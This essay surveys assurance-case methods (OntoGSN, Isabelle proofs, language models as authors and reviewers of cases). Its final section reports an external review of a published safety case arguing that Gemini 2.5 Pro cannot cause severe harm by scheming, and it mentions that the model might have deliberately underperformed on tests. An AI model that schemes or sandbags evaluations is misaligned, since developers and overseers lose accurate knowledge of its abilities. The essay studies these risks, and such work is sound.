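*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the GSN standard into 468 logical statements and 58 rules. An engineer can then ask which claims have no evidence, which evidence is more than 180 days old, or which claims a particular defeater challenges. Under one rule, an invalid assumption also invalidates every claim that depends on it as context.

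To see how this works, suppose the robot's safety case claims that it doesn't hit pedestrians, and supports this with two narrower claims:

- the detector reports pedestrians at least 3 metres away, with tests on recorded encounters as evidence;
- the robot stops within 3 metres of a report, with brake tests as evidence, on the assumption that it never travels faster than 6 km/h.

The operator now raises the speed limit to 10 km/h, and someone marks the assumption as invalid. The rule makes the braking claim invalid, and a query that follows the "supported by" links upwards finds that the top claim is also affected. The detection claim stays valid, so the engineers know to start with the brakes. If the robot takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, its stopping distance grows from about 1.5 metres to 3.3, so the braking claim really is false.

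These rules spread invalidity automatically, but not validity. If the engineers fit better brakes, a person still has to decide whether the claim holds again. That seems sensible, since the new brakes might have caused another problem.

The query may also have missed the detection claim. If the engineers recorded all their test encounters at 6 km/h, faster driving could blur the camera images and make the detector worse. Nobody linked the speed assumption to this claim, so the software does not flag it.

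### Proofs inside the case

Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. In *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019), Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues used it to build part of a security case for Tokeneer, which controls entry to a secure room. This put the argument and the proofs it cites in one system. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) develops this into a language for writing whole cases. Isabelle checks that the argument is well formed and consistent, and that its references point to things that exist.

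A proof usually has to be redone when the model changes. Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi (2019), in *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots*, show when an old one still counts. Suppose engineers have proved that a robot never enters an occupied space, using a simple model in which it just moves from place to place. They then write a more detailed model with speeds and emergency braking. The old guarantee carries over if two conditions hold:

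- whatever is always true in the simple model is also true in the detailed one, once the engineers have translated between their variables;
- every step in the detailed model corresponds to a step that the simple model allows.

Isabelle can check both conditions. The conditions preserve guarantees that something bad never happens, but not guarantees that the robot will make progress, because a robot that stands still also avoids every forbidden step. Gleirscher and colleagues see their method as a complement to ENTRUST, because ENTRUST changes a system's parameters during operation, while their method covers changes to the structure of the model.

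### What these checks catch and miss

Automatic checks are good at finding faults of form, such as a claim with no evidence, a link to a missing file, an argument that uses a term in two senses, or a step the notation forbids. People easily overlook these faults in a case with hundreds of elements, and software can search for them again after every change.

The same checks would accept a brake test from a different robot as evidence for the braking claim, as long as the link was in the right place. They would also accept the assumption that pedestrians always walk upright. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues state that their software doesn't check whether the statements in the boxes are meaningful or correct. A proof checked in Isabelle is certain, but the model it is about may be wrong. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* states that nobody can ever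 fully formalise an assurance case because people have to compare the model with the real system, which they do informally.

### Language models as authors

Judging whether evidence is relevant requires understanding the text, so researchers have turned to language models. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) summarises two early attempts. In 2023, Sivakumar and colleagues had moderate success in getting GPT-4 to write safety cases in GSN, but it lacked knowledge of the systems concerned. In 2025, Odu and colleagues had language models fill in patterns and compared the results with existing cases. They found the output "relatively good" but not good enough to certify a critical system without people.

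A newer system searches the manufacturer's own documents for evidence. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) tested it on a wildfire monitor that must comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The manufacturer may assess this product itself, but a small company often doesn't know which of its documents count as evidence. Given one requirement of the law, the software searches the company's files repeatedly and writes an argument with claims and evidence. It uses Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model that runs on local computers so that confidential documents stay inside the company.

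The software produced 70 cases for seven requirements. Of the 356 items of evidence in them, 307 (86%) referred to a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues suggest that the other 49 point to gaps in the company's documentation, though the search may have failed to find the right file. The 86% does not measure whether the sources support the claims. Nobody compared the 70 cases with cases written by experts.

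To judge whether claims were supported, the researchers trained a second program, based on the older language model BERT, on examples from 40 of the generated cases. They tested it on 24 pairs of statements from an independent auditor's records, and it classified 21 of them (88%) correctly. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 97%, even if the pairs were independent. The training examples of missing support came from mismatched parts of a case, such as evidence paired with an unrelated claim. Evidence that is on topic but too weak is harder to recognise and probably more common in practice.

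The wildfire monitor's product owner, also one of the paper's authors, then rated a sample of the program's answers, giving the explanations an average of 3.06 out of 5 and judging only 42% of the answers technically correct. The 42% is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 88%, and I would trust neither figure until more experts have rated more answers.

### Language models as reviewers

Other researchers have tested whether software can judge defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues started with about 170 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two human reviewers had marked each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it stated the flaw, the reason and the part of the argument affected. The reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged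 from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had agreed about and tested it on the rest. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, but this appears to count an answer as right if it matches either reviewer. In the test set, both reviewers gave only 1s and 2s for the flaw and the reason, so wherever they disagreed, any answer of 1 or 2 matched one of them. The program gave the top mark 169 times out of 184. Compared with one reviewer at a time, its F1 score was between 0.43 and 0.69. The expert reviewers agreed too little for their judgements to be a reliable standard.

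*LLMs as Judges* (2025) tests language models as reviewers of whole GSN cases. The researchers wrote established review criteria as logical rules and included them in the prompts for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the models reviewed relatively well, with DeepSeek-R1 first and GPT-4.1 second. Ikhwantri and colleagues object that such reviewers often give vague assessments because they don't have the technical documents behind the argument.

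A language model may also score explanations too highly. In the Cyber Resilience Act study, one gave a weaker program's explanations 3.27 out of 5, while the product owner gave them 1.94.

All these tests used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones would probably do better. But a stronger model wouldn't fix the tests' other limits, which include a sample of only 24 pairs and disagreement between two reviewers. Until there are better tests, it is safer to use language models to suggest defeaters and missing evidence, which a person can check, than to let them approve a case.

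### An outside review of a published case

Reviewers find different problems when they have time and no stake in the answer. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed an argument that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The main supporting claims are that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests suggest Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities.

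Six reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to review the case, working about a day a week for three months. Each first read it alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group wouldn't settle on one person's view too early. They then examined the scope of the case, drew up their own list of ways the model could cause harm, checked each element of the argument for defeaters, and wrote three countercases. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

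Many of the gaps they found concerned what the case was about. It didn't define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also gave no conditions under which it would stop being valid, although the developer was working to improve some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack.

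The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which is the basis for the case's conclusion that a model would need exceptional stealth. They found no real evidence for the premise and offered two counterexamples in which nobody needed stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is strong, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at losses of $1 billion.

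The test results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use, partly because the case couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. The reviewers tried a formal method for weighing this evidence and found that it made them think harder, but its results weren't directly useful. They reported their judgements in words because any numbers would have been too subjective.

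Google DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that it had accepted them as residual risks, but the case neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Some of these criticisms may be too harsh, because the reviewers judged the document as the basis for a deployment decision but couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had published it only as research.

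One round of review took about four person-months, and the reviewers expect developers to want a faster process. That much work might be acceptable for a case that changes with each major release. If software completes a new version of the case after every reconfiguration, outside reviewers can't read every version. They could examine the argument pattern, the models and the automatic checks before deployment, and read a sample of the stored versions afterwards.
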